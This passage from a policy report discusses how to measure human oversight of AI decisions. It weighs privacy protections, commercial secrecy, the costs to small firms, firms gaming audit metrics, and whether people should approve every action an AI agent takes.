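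Their main reply is to give each body no more detail than it needs. A statistics office needs totals, a researcher might need individual records without names, and only an investigator with a specific reason should be able to identify someone, perhaps with an independent adjudicator's approval. Totals can also be protected with *differential privacy*, which adds a small random amount to each figure to make it hard to work out whether a particular person is included.

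This protection makes small counts unreliable. An error of 20 hardly matters in a total of 40,000 insurance claims, but it makes a count of 15 disability decisions useless. Random audits avoid part of this problem, because a regulator can examine a few hundred files under strict confidentiality and publish only the error rate. Publishing results by industry and barring employers from using them in individual appraisals would remove much of the threat to workers, though workers would have to trust employers to comply.

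### Trade secrets and power over the data

AI companies could reasonably object that usage figures reveal where their business is growing. If a rival learned that hospitals had doubled their use of one company's model, it might rush to sell to hospitals. Stein and colleagues accept that this information is commercially sensitive, but say that publishing some of it could encourage useful competition.

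Combining companies' figures may not keep them confidential if there are only a few companies. If two companies supply nearly all the AI that hospitals use, either can subtract its own figure from the published total and learn the other's. Statistics offices routinely withhold such figures, merge them, or publish them late to prevent this. But complete secrecy would go too far. Stein and colleagues warn that commercial interests have conflicted with public safety where governments have promised full confidentiality for this kind of monitoring.

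Whoever held all the linked records would know a great deal about how hospitals, banks and courts work. A government could misuse that knowledge against opponents, and an AI company could use it to favour its own products. One answer is a *data trust*, in which representatives accountable to users decide who may see the data. Another is to leave the logs where they are and let auditors request random samples. This would avoid creating a central store that could be abused or stolen, but would make it harder to trace a fault that spanned several organisations.

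If the statistics office can't pass an insurer's answers to the regulator, the insurer has less reason to lie, but the office may learn of a dangerous practice and be unable to stop it. AI monitoring could follow the example of aviation, which keeps confidential reports of near misses separate from compulsory reports of accidents.

### Small firms and gaming

Detailed records cost a small firm more per decision than a large one. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate that complying with the Act will cost €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems. The estimate covers much more than keeping logs. If the whole cost fell in one year, a lender that made 500,000 decisions would pay 5 to 8 cents for each, while one that made 500 would pay €48 to €81.

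Governments can reduce this burden by exempting small firms, and the 2026 amendments to the Act simplify some of their duties, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. But exempting them from measurement could hide a large part of the problem. In the US court cases that Stanford researchers examined, the lawyers who filed invented citations overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. Sampling is better because a regulator could audit a few hundred small firms a year at its own expense, leave the rest alone, and still get a result that applies to all of them.

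Any measure that affects a firm's reputation gives the firm a reason to improve the number instead of the oversight. A firm can remove an identifier, leave files open to lengthen its recorded review times, or move sensitive work to a model on its own computers. An audit would be harder to manipulate if it sampled from a list of decisions instead of a list of AI uses. An insurer can hide that AI recommended refusing a claim, but the refusal and the claimant's name are still on file. The auditor might not learn that AI was involved, but could still find that the decision was wrong.

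### Should a person have to approve every action?

One alternative to measuring oversight is to require it. In *AI Agents*, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, argues that a professional should approve any agent's action that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure before the action takes effect. This is appealing when the harm would be irreversible. A doctor who has to approve a prescription, for example, at least has a chance to stop a wrong dose.

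Anthropic argues that it is too early for governments to prescribe how people must supervise agents. It says that requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that rules should instead ensure that people can monitor agents effectively and step in when necessary. In a separate article on trustworthy agents, Anthropic says that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for permission. Its programming agent, Claude Code, can let users review and edit a whole plan before work starts, then intervene at any point.

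The two positions are closer than they seem, because the Center for AI Policy doesn't propose approval of every action. In the claims office, the system makes 2,000 tool calls a day, so an employee who had to approve each one in a seven-hour day would have less than 13 seconds per call. Approving only the final decision on each of the 400 claims would leave 63 seconds per claim, and reviewing only the 40 with the highest stakes would leave more than ten minutes. A narrow rule could therefore lead to closer scrutiny than a broad one, if someone picked the right 40 claims.

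Anthropic's argument is sound in that an approval nobody thinks about adds little except delay. It is weaker as a reason to wait, because only a few workplaces measure whether people can intervene effectively. A government that accepted Anthropic's standard would need evidence that firms met it, such as results from seeded-error tests or random audits.

A rule requiring approval would also make approvals less useful as data. At present, some firms have a person approve each decision and others don't, which may reflect how seriously each firm takes oversight. If the law required approval everywhere, nearly every firm, including the claims office, would report that a person had approved 100 per cent of its decisions.
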